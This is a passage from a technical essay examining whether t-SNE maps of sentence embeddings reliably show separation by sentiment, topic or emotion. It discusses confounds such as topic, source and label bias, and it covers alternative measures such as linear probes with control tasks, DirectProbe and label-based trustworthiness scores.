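The last factor is the same for all of a point's neighbours, so it cancels when the algorithm divides by the total. In the example, adding 10 changes the numerators from $e^{-1}$ and $e^{-4}$ to $e^{-11}$ and $e^{-14}$, but the partner's probability is still 0.909. The perplexity is also unchanged, so the algorithm chooses the same width, and its later steps depend only on the probabilities.

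| Added to every squared distance | Distance, same sentiment | Distance, opposite sentiment | Silhouette of the vectors | Silhouette of the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 3.74 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 10.05 | 10.20 | 0.015 | 0.90 |

In the last row, sentences of opposite sentiment are only 1.5% farther apart than sentences of the same sentiment, but the map is identical to the one in the first row.

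Bergam and colleagues prove that any dataset can be turned into a copy whose silhouette is any chosen fraction of the original's, while t-SNE has exactly the same possible maps for both at every perplexity. A map with a perfect silhouette of 1 can therefore come from data with any silhouette between 0 and 1. They built such a copy of a dataset of 2,638 cells from a genetics study, and its map was hard to tell from the original's.

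In an extreme case, they used 200 points that were all the same distance apart. Changing the squared distances by about 1% or less was enough to make t-SNE produce strikingly different maps. However, they designed these changes to produce particular maps. Accidental changes of that size wouldn't be expected to line up with sentiment labels, so a map with cleanly separated colours is still good evidence that the vectors differ by label, but not that they differ by much.

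### When ignoring the constant helps

The constant $C$ can be interpreted as content unique to each sentence, such as a name or a turn of phrase. If every sentence has its own coordinate, with the value $\sqrt{C/2}$ for that sentence and zero for all others, then any two sentences differ on two of these coordinates. This adds $C/2 + C/2 = C$ to their squared distance. With $C = 100$, the value is about 7.1.

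Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring this content can usefully filter out noise in high-dimensional data. For example, suppose that each sentence vector has 768 numbers, which vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the centres of the positive and negative sentences are 15 apart. Two sentences of the same sentiment are typically 39.2 apart, and two of opposite sentiment 42.0, so the silhouette is only about 0.07. But a flat boundary halfway between the centres would divide the sentiments almost perfectly. In a sample of about a thousand sentences, nearly all of a sentence's closest neighbours would share its sentiment, and t-SNE would probably show two clean groups. Those groups would reflect a real separation, so the low silhouette would be more misleading than the plot.

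This filtering has limits because real noise doesn't add the same amount to every squared distance. In the example, squared distances within a sentiment average 1,536, with a standard deviation of about 78. Opposite sentiment adds 225, well above that standard deviation. In the earlier example, where a single coordinate was +1 or −1, opposite sentiment added only 4, far too little to stand out.

The theorem of Arora and colleagues for Gaussian clouds follows the same pattern. In $d$ dimensions, each cloud has a radius of about $d^{1/2}$, but t-SNE can separate the clouds when their centres are only about $d^{1/4}$ apart, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For 768 dimensions, these figures are 28 and 5.

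The exaggeration therefore does little harm to the claim that the vectors contain enough information to tell positive from negative. But it undermines any claim about how strong the separation is, including the claim that sentiment is one of the main things by which the model organises its sentences. Sentiment accounts for three quarters of the squared distance between opposite sentences in the first row of the table and 3% in the last, and a reader can't tell from the map which case applies.

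Many researchers run PCA before t-SNE. PCA discards some of the unique content, so adding a constant no longer leaves the map exactly the same. But when Bergam and colleagues ran PCA first on 1,000 points from two Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions, datasets with very different silhouettes still produced similar maps.

### Points that hide the groups, and points that the groups hide

A map can also show less separation than the vectors have. Bergam and colleagues represented 2,225 BBC news articles on business, entertainment, politics, sport and technology as RoBERTa vectors of 1,024 numbers each. Adding 220 artificial points halved the map's silhouette score for the five topics. They computed the score only on the original articles, whose vectors had not changed.

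Each artificial point was the average of a large cluster's centre and ten randomly chosen articles. Averaging removes most of the content unique to one article, so the new point is unusually close to everything else. Two vectors of 2,000 independent numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, are typically 63 apart, but each is only 45 from the mean. A point at the mean can therefore become the nearest neighbour of almost every other point and receive probability that would have gone to members of the same group. On 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, a single point at the mean was enough to destroy the two groups on the map.

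Ordinary text collections may contain similar points without anyone designing them. A long news round-up that covers all five topics could have a vector near the middle of the collection. Long texts in general could too, because averaging over many tokens tends to lose what is specific to any one of them. A few such texts would probably distort the map less than 220 points designed to distort it.

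Distant points had no such effect. When Bergam and colleagues added 1,100 outliers to the news articles, one for every two articles, the topic groups stayed intact. This is because t-SNE gives every point a minimum total probability, which always creates some attraction towards the others.

On a finished t-SNE map with many points, the gap between one point and all the others is provably at most about 3.3 times the width of the others (or 3.3 units, if the others span less than 1). In practice, the gap was rarely more than 0.2 times the width. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds with the ordinary records, while PCA kept most of the frauds apart.

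Badly broken outputs may therefore not stand out on a map of generated text. If a generator responded to some requests for joyful text with repetitive loops, those responses might appear at the edge of the "joy" group and look like ordinary members.

This result seems to conflict with the review by Jeon, Park and colleagues, which lists finding outliers among the tasks that suit t-SNE. The review cites a study in which people found outliers better with t-SNE and UMAP than with methods such as PCA. Perhaps mild outliers remain visible as stray points, while extreme ones lose the distance that made them extreme. In any case, a reader can't use the map to judge how unusual a sentence is.

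### Clusters that t-SNE misses

Yang and colleagues found five datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE didn't show. The datasets came from fields such as forest radar, cell biology and particle physics, and had between 58,000 and 11 million points. In each one, the high neighbour probabilities were concentrated within clusters, so the information about the clusters was available when t-SNE started to arrange the points. Three of the maps looked like a diamond full of small fragments, one like a ball and one like a tangle of hair.

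On the three smallest datasets, Yang and colleagues tried perplexities from 10 to 150 and also replaced the heavy-tailed curve on the map with lighter-tailed versions, but no major clusters appeared. They then tried two other optimisation methods. One found arrangements with a lower t-SNE loss on all three datasets, but these didn't show the clusters either.

*Stochastic Cluster Embedding* describes a different method that did show the clusters, and its maps had a higher t-SNE loss. This means the failure came from the quantity that t-SNE minimizes, not from a poor search for the minimum. Yang, Chen and Corander also helped develop this other method, so they had an interest in finding cases where t-SNE fails, but the higher loss is hard to explain unless the quantity being minimized is at fault.

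t-SNE rewards a map for matching small neighbourhoods. With 58,000 points and a perplexity of 30, each point's effective neighbours make up only about 0.05% of the data. A cluster of many thousands of points is then held together only by chains of small, overlapping neighbourhoods, while all the points repel one another. The alternative method weakens this repulsion as neighbouring points move closer together.

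Maps of sentiment and topic usually seem to have far fewer points, so 30 neighbours cover a much larger share of each class. The BBC articles grouped by topic until Bergam and colleagues added their artificial points. This kind of failure is more plausible for a map of a complete training set, such as MacLaSa's, which has 20,000 sentences per attribute.

Mixed colours can also be an accurate picture of the vectors, because labels don't have to form separate clusters. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) examines a dataset with six labels. The relationships between neighbours, measured before making the map, suggested about three clusters: one label on its own, a group of two labels, and a group of three. The map showed roughly this arrangement.

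Some of the eight emotion labels in DASC's data could overlap, with sadness and fear, for example, sharing a region. Texts with the same label can also form several clusters, for instance if positive film reviews and positive restaurant reviews lie far apart. A researcher who expects one cluster per label might then reject an accurate map and keep changing the settings until an inaccurate one shows the expected clusters.

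### Does t-SNE at least show whether classes mix?

Interviews by Jeon, Park and colleagues suggest researchers tune their maps like this. Of 12 researchers who regularly used such plots, eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get an interpretable or attractive picture with well-separated classes or clusters. Four said they did so without understanding what the settings did. Three had chosen UMAP partly because they thought reviewers might criticise a less familiar method.

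Twelve people is a small sample, but the review of 136 published papers supports the same conclusion. Most of the papers didn't report the settings, and 44% gave no reason for their choice of method. All of them were about visual analytics, the study of how people use graphics to analyse data, and researchers in that field should know these methods better than most. The review doesn't cover research on text generation, but there is little reason to expect better habits there.

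Jeon, Park and colleagues consider both PCA and multidimensional scaling better suited than t-SNE to judging how well labelled classes separate. Multidimensional scaling arranges points so that distances on the plot match the original distances as closely as possible. But the researchers grant that t-SNE shows well how much classes mix. This matters because much of what people claim from maps of sentiment and topic is that the colours don't mix.

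The evidence for this comes from *Classes are not Clusters* (Jeon, Kuo and colleagues, 2023), which compares how separated each pair of classes is in the original data and on a t-SNE map. It covers 94 labelled datasets, mapped at perplexities from 1 to 1,024, and measures separation with two scores. One responds mainly to whether the classes overlap, and the other also responds to the size of the gap between them.

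t-SNE made classes look too well separated at intermediate perplexities and not separated enough at very low or high ones, as measured by the score that includes the gap. The maps were fairly accurate at every perplexity when measured by the overlap score, though they tended to exaggerate separation slightly at intermediate ones. In a collection of clothing photographs, for example, pullovers, coats and shirts overlapped in the original data and on all five maps that Jeon, Kuo and colleagues inspected. Trousers and dresses barely overlapped in the data, and the distance between them on the map varied with perplexity.

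This fits the result on added constants. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes how much farther away sentences of the opposite sentiment are, but not which sentences are nearest to each other. Mixing depends mostly on the order of the distances, while the size of the gap depends on the distances themselves. This is a mathematical reason why t-SNE could be reliable about mixing and unreliable about gaps.

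Both the artificial points in the news experiment and the clusters that t-SNE missed made the data look less separated than they were. Mixed colours on a map are thus weak evidence that a model fails to distinguish two attributes. Cleanly separated colours are fairly strong evidence that most sentences have neighbours with the same label, provided that the labels weren't used to compute the vectors. A researcher can reasonably safely say this much about a map, but "clearly separated" and "strong controllability" are stronger claims.

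A PCA plot can look just as clean. In the example with 768 numbers and centres 15 apart, PCA would put the two sentiments about 15 apart on its first axis, with a standard deviation of about 1 within each. The silhouette would be close to 0.9 on the plot, compared with 0.07 in the full vectors.

Unlike t-SNE, PCA also gives the share of the variance that each axis accounts for, which here would be about 7% for the sentiment axis. A reader could see that sentiment is a real difference between the sentences but a small part of the total variation. But if differences in length or writing style accounted for more of the variation than sentiment did, a PCA plot could leave sentiment out, and only the t-SNE map might show it.

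## Is it the attribute that separates the points?

Positive and negative sentences usually differ in more than sentiment. They may come from different publications, use different stock words or cover different topics. Any of these differences can separate the points on the plot, and so can sentence length when the vectors are averages. The colours show only the property the researcher chose, so they don't reveal which difference separated the points.

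### How topic can pass for sentiment

Suppose a researcher plots 100 sentences with this mix of sentiments and topics:

| | Food | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 45 | 5 |
| Negative | 5 | 45 |

Suppose also that the network's vectors encode topic but not sentiment. The map will show two groups of 50 points, one about food and one about politics. In the food group 45 sentences are positive, and in the politics group 45 are negative, so if the researcher colours the points by sentiment, the colours will match the groups for 90% of the sentences. A reader would probably conclude that the network tells positive from negative with a few mistakes.

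Checking nearest neighbours wouldn't expose the error. Sentiment is mixed at random within each group, so the nearest neighbour of a positive food sentence has a 44 in 49 chance of being positive too. For a negative food sentence, the chance of a negative neighbour is only 4 in 49, but there are few such sentences. Over the whole collection, about 82% of sentences would have a nearest neighbour with the same sentiment, compared with about half if sentiment and topic were unrelated.

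Only the five negative sentences about food and the five positive ones about politics can show whether the map groups sentences by topic or by sentiment. Here they appear with the other sentences on their topic, whereas vectors that encoded only sentiment would put the negative food sentences with the negative politics ones, and the positive politics sentences with the positive food ones. Colouring the same map a second time, by topic, makes this easier to see. The groups match topic for 100% of the sentences and sentiment for 90%, and with sentiment-only vectors these figures would be reversed. On a real map with ragged groups, though, ten points may not be enough to tell the two cases apart.

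A better test is to balance the table by collecting more sentences of the rare kinds until each cell has 45. Cutting every cell to five would leave too few points for a useful map. t-SNE then has to run again, because each point's position depends on all the others. If the vectors encode only topic, each group would be half positive and half negative, and the match with sentiment would fall from 90% to 50%. If they also encode sentiment, the positive and negative points may occupy different parts of each topic's group.

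A model may separate sentiment even when the sentiment colours are mixed within a topic, because a large difference in topic can hide a smaller one in sentiment. Running t-SNE separately on each topic avoids this problem.

Balancing also controls only for recorded properties. If the positive food sentences came from restaurant reviews and the negative ones from hygiene inspections, the table would look balanced, but the points on the map could still separate by source rather than sentiment.

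### Where the texts come from

Text vectors often group by source. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) took newspaper articles, executive orders and summaries of congressional bills, all labelled with the same 21 policy categories, and sorted their vectors into 21 clusters. They then measured purity, the extent to which each cluster consists of a single category. Across ten embedding models, purity was only 0.21 to 0.33. Removing information about source from the vectors raised it for every model, to between 0.30 and 0.48.

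Language had an even stronger effect. For Swiss court summaries in German and French, the first axis of a PCA plot split the two languages almost perfectly. With one multilingual model, the nearest text to a summary was its counterpart in the other language only 18% of the time. Removing the language information raised this share to 75%.

The removal method, called LEACE, looks for the projection $P$ that changes the vectors $X$ as little as possible while leaving them uncorrelated with the unwanted property $C$:

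$$\min_P\ \mathbb{E}\lVert PX - X\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Cov}(PX, C) = 0$$

A researcher could remove linear information about source from the sentence vectors, so that no linear classifier can predict the source better than by always guessing the most common one, and then redraw the t-SNE map. If the sentiment groups disappeared, source would be a likely explanation for them.

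Erasing a property also damages any attribute that correlates with it. Suppose that in the 100-sentence table, coordinate $s$ is +1 for positive sentences and −1 for negative ones, and coordinate $t$ is +1 for food and −1 for politics. Their correlation is 0.8, so erasing topic replaces $s$ with $s - 0.8t$. The positive food sentences move from 1 to 0.2 and the negative political ones from −1 to −0.2. These 90 sentences now form two groups 0.4 apart instead of 2, although the original vectors encoded sentiment perfectly. Within each topic, positive and negative sentences are still 2 apart, so the comparison within topics remains valid.

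Gu and colleagues and Ding and colleagues both used film reviews for sentiment and news stories for topic, so the difference in source could explain a gap between sentiment and topic, but not one between positive and negative reviews from the same website. Gu and colleagues also used a third source, online comments, for toxicity. When they removed the penalty on the gaps between aspects, control of sentiment and topic got worse, but the score for non-toxic text rose from 90.7% to 95.3%. They attribute the rise to the reviews and news stories already being mostly non-toxic.

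How the points group also depends on what varies in the collection. Besides sentiment and topic, Pimentel and colleagues tested whether clusters of GPT-2 vectors predict who wrote a text, using about 38,000 news articles by 46 authors. As with topic, the clusters predicted this reasonably well only when they were learned on the articles themselves. They may reflect subject matter rather than style, because each author had written at least 400 articles and many journalists cover the same subjects for years.

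Simple surface features seem to matter less. Pimentel and colleagues also used the clusters to predict the percentage of punctuation or very common words in a text, but even with large models, the clusters explained only about 20% of the variation. A difference in punctuation alone is therefore unlikely to produce two clean groups in vectors like these, though it might if the classifier were trained on question marks.

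### When topic predicts emotion

Topics and emotions can be correlated in emotion datasets, as in the lopsided table. Wegge and Klinger (2023), in *Topic Bias in Emotion Classification*, used software to sort the texts in six collections by topic and checked which emotions went with which topics. In ISEAR, a collection of personal experiences, death went with sadness, exams with joy, and alcohol with disgust.

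They then trained emotion classifiers on all topics except one, and compared the scores on familiar topics with those on the topic left out. These are the F1 scores, in per cent, for the five collections with emotion labels:

| Collection | Familiar topics | Topic left out |
|---|---|---|
| ISEAR, personal experiences | 68 | 59 |
| enISEAR, personal experiences | 74 | 69 |
| enVENT, personal experiences | 55 | 51 |
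| SSEC, tweets | 47 | 46 |
| Tales, fairy tales | 85 | 84 |

The gap is largest in the three collections for which researchers asked people to describe an event that had caused a given emotion. People asked to describe a sad event often think of a death, so the request ties the emotion to a topic. The tweets and fairy tales were not written in response to such a request.

Unfamiliar vocabulary may explain part of the gap. The classifiers also did far better on unfamiliar topics than a network that had learned only topic would, so they must have learned something about emotion. But a t-SNE map of ISEAR could easily look cleaner than what the network has learned about emotion justifies.

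Wegge and Klinger also tried training the network to hide topic while it learned emotion. This raised the score for left-out topics from 59 to 65 on ISEAR but halved it, from 46 to 23, on the tweets, apparently because the tweets gave the classifier little information besides topic. In 2018, Bostan and Klinger had compared 14 datasets and found that emotion classifiers transfer badly between them. Wegge and Klinger suspect that differences in topic are a major reason.

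News stories show a similar link between topic and sentiment. Gu and colleagues tested GeDi, an older system that steers a generator with classifiers. When the request combined a topic with negative sentiment, GeDi got the topic right in 80.0% of outputs for world news and 75.7% for business. With positive sentiment, this fell to 61.4% and 54.3%. Sport hardly changed, and science/technology rose from 80.1% with negative sentiment to 90.2% with positive. Gu and colleagues attribute the drops to the grim subjects of much world and business news, and Ding and colleagues explained their map in the same way. Such subjects could put a story near negative reviews even if it is written neutrally.

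In dialogue, the preceding conversation can play the same role as topic. A sad reply often follows a sad remark, and DASC's decoder has access to the conversation when it computes the reply's vectors. DASC's emotion map may therefore partly show which conversations were sad.

Zhang and colleagues recognised this problem when they tested the generated text. In the ordinary test, the requested emotion was that of the real reply, so a model could match it just by writing the most likely reply. They therefore requested each of the eight emotions for each of 100 conversations, so that the conversation no longer predicted the requested emotion. DASC's accuracy fell from 86% to 65%, and that of CTRL, a method that puts the requested attributes in the input, from 77% to 43%. Some of the drop probably comes from giving rare emotions the same weight as common ones. There is no corresponding map in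 which each conversation has replies in all eight emotions.

### Giveaway words

A network can also separate sentiments by recognising a few words. *CausalSent* (2025) reports that in IMDb film reviews, the word "love" goes with an 18.4% higher chance of a positive label. The word often does express the sentiment, but "I wanted to love this film" is probably from a negative review.

*UNMASK* (2026) lists word-based rules that act as features in a sentiment classifier for short film reviews. One rule for positive sentiment matches "best", "terrific" or "perfect", and one for negative sentiment matches "worst", "cheap" or "lazy". The reviews average only 19 tokens, compared with 231 for IMDb, and their features depend more on single words. Many t-SNE plots of sentiment also use short sentences, so a list of a few dozen words might reproduce much of the separation in those plots.

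A sentiment model can rely on a word that has no emotional meaning. *Disentangling Bias by Modeling Intra- and Inter-modal Causal Attention* (2025) describes a model that rates the sentiment of video clips. The model misread a positive remark because it contained "even", a word that appeared mostly in negative training examples. In another remark, the word "its" misled the model, although the remark also contained "bad" and "diabolical".

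The balanced table works here too, with "contains *love*" and "doesn't contain *love*" in place of food and politics. If positive and negative sentences still separate among those that contain the word, the word alone can't explain the separation.

### Where the labels come from

A classifier supplied both the colours on DASC's emotion map and the labels that DASC learned from. Random errors in those labels would mostly add a few points of the wrong colour. Systematic errors are more serious, because they can put mislabelled replies neatly inside the wrong group.

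There is some evidence of this for gender style. Human judges noticed that DASC associated soldiers with the male style and childcare with the female one. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the gender classifier learned such stereotypes from its training data and passed them on through its labels. Separate groups on the gender map could then partly reflect occupations. Scoring the generated text wouldn't reveal this, because Zhang and colleagues scored it with the same classifiers. For emotion, however, the human judges put accuracy at 88%, close to the automatic score of 86%, so the labels can't be badly wrong overall.

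An experimental design in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) shows how strongly labels can be biased. A hidden factor matches the true class in half of the examples and takes a random class in the other half. Where the two differ, the hidden factor's class replaces the true label 80% of the time. With the four topics of AG News, the final labels match the true topic in 70% of the examples and the hidden factor in 92.5%. A map of vectors that encoded only the hidden factor would therefore separate the labels more cleanly than a map of vectors that encoded the true topic.

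The framework of Zhu and colleagues raises a different problem, because GPT-4 wrote its training texts on request, including 8,798 for sentiment and 10,599 for topic. A model asked for a fearful text is likely to make the fear obvious. The samples Zhu and colleagues published, which come from models trained on these texts, suggest that this happened. The disgust sample opens with "I am utterly appalled and repulsed", and the fear sample contains the word "fear".

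Texts written on request can also share a setting. Of the three samples for fear, each from a different version of Qwen2-7B, two take place at night in dark streets, with shadows and suspicious sounds. Three samples are weak evidence, but if the training texts follow the same pattern, a network could separate fear from joy by recognising night scenes. The topic link in ISEAR arose in much the same way, except that people wrote those texts.

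If the plotted responses came from GPT-4 or from models trained on its texts, the plots show how well the attributes separate in text written to make them unmistakable. Ordinary reviews and conversations would be a harder test. Plotting some alongside the generated texts would show how much of the separation depends on this way of writing.

### Points in the wrong group

A point among dots of another colour may reflect a mistake by the network, a wrong label or an ambiguous text. In *KG-Neighbor*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined points whose label differed from that of most of their 15 nearest neighbours on a UMAP plot, which raises the same question as a t-SNE plot. A language model read each point's text without seeing the plot and judged separately whether the text fitted its own label and whether it fitted the neighbours' label.

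These four examples are questions from Stack Overflow, a website for programmers. In each case, all 15 neighbours had the same label, which differed from the question's own:

| Question | Its label | Neighbours' label | Which label fits the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reading java .properties file from bash" | bash | spring | Its own |
| "Trying to get rsync to copy files back to svn" | osx | svn | The neighbours' |
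| "DB backup problem with Spring/Hibernate" | spring | hibernate | Both |
| "How come it is so expensive?" | ajax | magento | Neither |

Only the first example clearly counts against the vectors or the map. In the second, the point's position seems more accurate than its label. In the third, no position could satisfy a reader who expects each question to have one topic.

Kim and colleagues then moved texts that mentioned the same facts closer together. This mainly reduced the number of points like the first example. Wrong labels and texts that fitted neither label were harder to eliminate, as expected if better vectors can't fix them. But ambiguity doesn't explain every messy map. With vectors from an ordinary BERT model, more than 60% of the Stack Overflow questions had neighbours with a different label, and a newer model did much better on the same questions.

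Emotions are probably at least as ambiguous as programming topics. Two native speakers judged whether replies from DASC and the systems compared with it showed the requested emotion, and they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). "I can't believe you came all this way" could express joy or surprise, but on a map with one colour per reply, one of those readings counts as wrong. Some stray points are therefore normal in a map of real conversations, and a map without any may contain no ambiguous texts.

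## How can separation be measured without the map?

The silhouette score, nearest-neighbour agreement and linear-probe accuracy all use the original sentence vectors, so t-SNE can't distort them. They detect different kinds of separation, and the same vectors can score near zero on one and perfectly on another.

### Three scores that can disagree

Suppose 1,000 positive sentences are spread evenly along a line 100 units long, and 1,000 negative sentences along a parallel line 5 units away. Position along the lines might reflect how formal the sentences are. A straight boundary halfway between the lines separates the sentiments without error, but the silhouette is only about 0.02. On average, a sentence is about 33 units from the others of its own sentiment and 34 from those of the opposite one, because most of the distance comes from formality.

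The silhouette score is high when groups are compact and have space between them, so a low score doesn't show that a model confuses the sentiments. Noise in many dimensions also lowers it. The score is most useful for comparing vectors of the same size, such as those from one layer before and after fine-tuning.

PCA can also miss the gap between parallel bands, because the direction that separates them accounts for only 0.7% of the variance. *Trustworthy Dimensionality Reduction* (Roy, 2021) uses two long clusters like these to show that the first principal component can miss the difference between classes.

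Nearest-neighbour agreement is the average share of a sentence's $k$ nearest neighbours that have its label:

$$A_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_k(i)} \mathbf{1}[\ell_j = \ell_i]$$

Here $N_k(i)$ is the set of neighbours and $\ell_i$ is the label. The score detects local grouping whatever the shape of the groups, and the parallel bands score 100% for $k = 10$. But if 90% of the sentences are positive, random neighbours agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Near-duplicates and multiple sentences from the same review also raise the score.

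The score can also be too low. Huang, Fujiwara and colleagues (2026) note in *MAPLE* that distances become more alike as the number of dimensions grows, which makes lists of neighbours sensitive to noise. In the earlier example, where only one of the 768 numbers carries sentiment, a sentence's nearest neighbour among 1,000 sentences would share its sentiment only about 55% of the time.

A linear probe can find that one number. It learns a weight for each coordinate and predicts

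$$P(\text{positive} \mid s) = \sigma(w \cdot s + b)$$

where $s$ is the sentence vector, $w$ and $b$ are the learned weights and offset, and $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. The network that produced the vectors stays frozen.

The accuracy must be measured on held-out sentences. With GPT-2 medium's 1,024 coordinates, a flat boundary can fit any labelling of up to 1,025 training sentences, even a random one, unless the vectors have a special arrangement, such as three on one line.

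| Arrangement of the vectors | Silhouette | Nearest neighbour has same label | Best flat boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parallel bands | 0.02 | 100% | 100% |
| Tight clusters at the corners of a square, same label on each diagonal | 0.29 | 100% | 75% |
| 768 numbers, centres 15 apart | 0.07 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 768 numbers, label in one of them | 0.001 | About 55% | 100% |

The square could arise if a network encoded sentiment in opposite directions for film and restaurant reviews. A linear probe for sentiment would get at most three of the four corners right, though a probe fitted to either kind of review alone would do perfectly.

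### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe is a trained classifier, so high accuracy may partly reflect what the probe learned. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this effect with probes that predicted each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. The probes' inputs came from ELMo, an older network that computes a vector for each word in context.

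For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. If "dog" drew "verb", it was a verb in every sentence. A probe can learn this only by memorising which tag goes with which word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

| Vectors | Probe | Part of speech | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
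| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained layers on ELMo's word vectors | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The larger probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task, so its extra capacity mostly helped it memorise. Dropout, a common way to stop a network from memorising, didn't reliably help.

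The last two rows show that accuracy alone can hide the effect of training. Linear probes scored almost the same on ELMo's second layer as on untrained layers, but the probe on the untrained layers was much better at the control task, so it probably relied more on recognising individual words.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but always has the same tag in the control task, which makes pure memorisation the best strategy there. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.5% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of those tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. Because the vectors contain information about which word they represent, control accuracy doesn't come from the probe alone.

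*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the vectors. A label takes 1 bit if the probe gives it a probability of 0.5 and 0.15 bits if the probability is 0.9. Probes that learn the task from fewer examples or with simpler weights produce a shorter code, even if their final accuracy is the same. The paper reports that this approach doesn't need the careful tuning that selectivity does.

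Control tasks need to be adapted for sentiment because most sentences, unlike words, occur only once. If every sentence gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of held-out sentences, and every probe's control accuracy will be about 50%. The random labels therefore have to be assigned to something that recurs, such as topic or source.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) provides an example of how to measure separation without the map. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will help the model when transplanted into a direct answer. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps the link between position and success but breaks any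 other link between the states and success. All 50 probes scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The average gap was 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

The equivalent for sentiment is to shuffle the labels within each topic. In the lopsided collection of food and politics sentences, a probe that uses only topic would score 90% on both the real and the shuffled labels, a selectivity of zero. A probe that also uses sentiment would score 100% on the real labels and 90% on the shuffled ones.

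A review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), interprets high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property. For sentiment, this holds only if the control includes the likely confounds. If the labels were shuffled across the whole collection, the topic-only probe would have a selectivity of 40 points without using any information about sentiment.

### Studying the labels without a probe

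Probe results can also vary for uninteresting reasons. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DirectProbe*, trained the same classifier several times on the meanings of prepositions, and its accuracy varied by as much as about 8% between runs. Their alternative looks at the geometry of the vectors directly:

1. Start with every labelled vector as its own cluster.
2. Find the two closest clusters with the same label and merge them, unless the merged cluster would overlap one with a different label.
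3. Repeat until no more merges are possible.

Two clusters overlap if their convex hulls do. A cluster's convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that contains all its points, like a rubber band stretched around pins. If the method ends with one cluster per label, a flat boundary can separate any two labels. The method would end with two clusters, separated by a gap of 5, for the parallel bands and at least three clusters for the four corners of the square.

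The distances between clusters provide information that accuracy doesn't. When Zhou and Srikumar fine-tuned BERT to recognise relations between nouns, the smallest distance between clusters grew from 0.42 to 4.73, while the best classifier's accuracy rose only from 86.9% to 90.0%. Across five tasks, at least 93% of the best classifier's errors were between labels whose clusters were separated by distances in the lowest third of the range. For a model with eight emotion labels, these distances could therefore predict which emotions a classifier would mix up.

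A larger gap could mean that all the vectors got longer. In their later work on BERT, Zhou and Srikumar found that the clusters moved in different directions and by different amounts, so stretching alone doesn't explain the change.

A few awkward points can greatly change the number of clusters. On a task with 17 parts of speech, four of the five networks produced exactly 17 clusters, but RoBERTa-large produced 1,487. A linear classifier using RoBERTa-large's embeddings still labelled 99.97% of its training words correctly, so the cluster count alone would make the network look far worse than it was.

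With few sentences, DirectProbe is likely to overstate separation. If 1,000 sentence vectors have 1,024 coordinates each, it will almost always find one cluster per label, even for random labels, for the same reason that a linear probe can fit them. It needs either many more sentences than coordinates or vectors shortened with PCA. In both cases, it also needs a run with shuffled labels for comparison.

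### Classes need not be clusters

Researchers often judge a t-SNE map by how cleanly the colours separate, although the classes may not form separate clusters in the original vectors.

In *Sanity check for class-coloring-based evaluation of dimension reduction techniques* (2014), Michaël Aupetit criticised judging a map by how well it separates the class colours. He proposed testing whether the classes are separable in the original data, then merging those that overlap or keeping only one of them. Colours that still mix on the map then indicate a fault in the map. But Jeon, Kuo and colleagues point out that separable classes can still touch and that one class can consist of several clusters, so a map of classes that pass the check need not show one separate cluster per label.

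Jeon, Kuo and colleagues compare the separation before and after projection instead. For every pair of classes $i$ and $j$, they compute a separation score from 0 to 1 in the original vectors, $M_{ij}(X)$, and on the map, $M_{ij}(Z)$. Two measures then average the losses and the gains over all pairs:

$$\text{Label-Trustworthiness} = 1 - \text{avg}\,\max(M_{ij}(X) - M_{ij}(Z),\ 0)$$

$$\text{Label-Continuity} = 1 - \text{avg}\,\max(M_{ij}(Z) - M_{ij}(X),\ 0)$$

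Low Label-Trustworthiness means that the map hides separation, and low Label-Continuity means that it exaggerates separation. As an invented example, take three emotions:

| Pair | Separation in the vectors | Separation on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Joy and sadness | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Joy and surprise | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Sadness and surprise | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Label-Trustworthiness is 0.97 and Label-Continuity is 0.77. Most of the exaggeration comes from joy and surprise, so the scores for individual pairs are worth reporting along with the average.

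The silhouette is unsuitable for measuring separation here. Adding a constant to all distances lowers it, and moving from two dimensions to hundreds has much the same effect, so almost any map would seem to exaggerate the separation in the original embeddings. Jeon, Kuo and colleagues recommend two other scores. Distance consistency counts how many points lie closer to another class's centre than to their own, and an adjusted version of the Calinski-Harabasz index compares the spread within classes with the distances between their centres.

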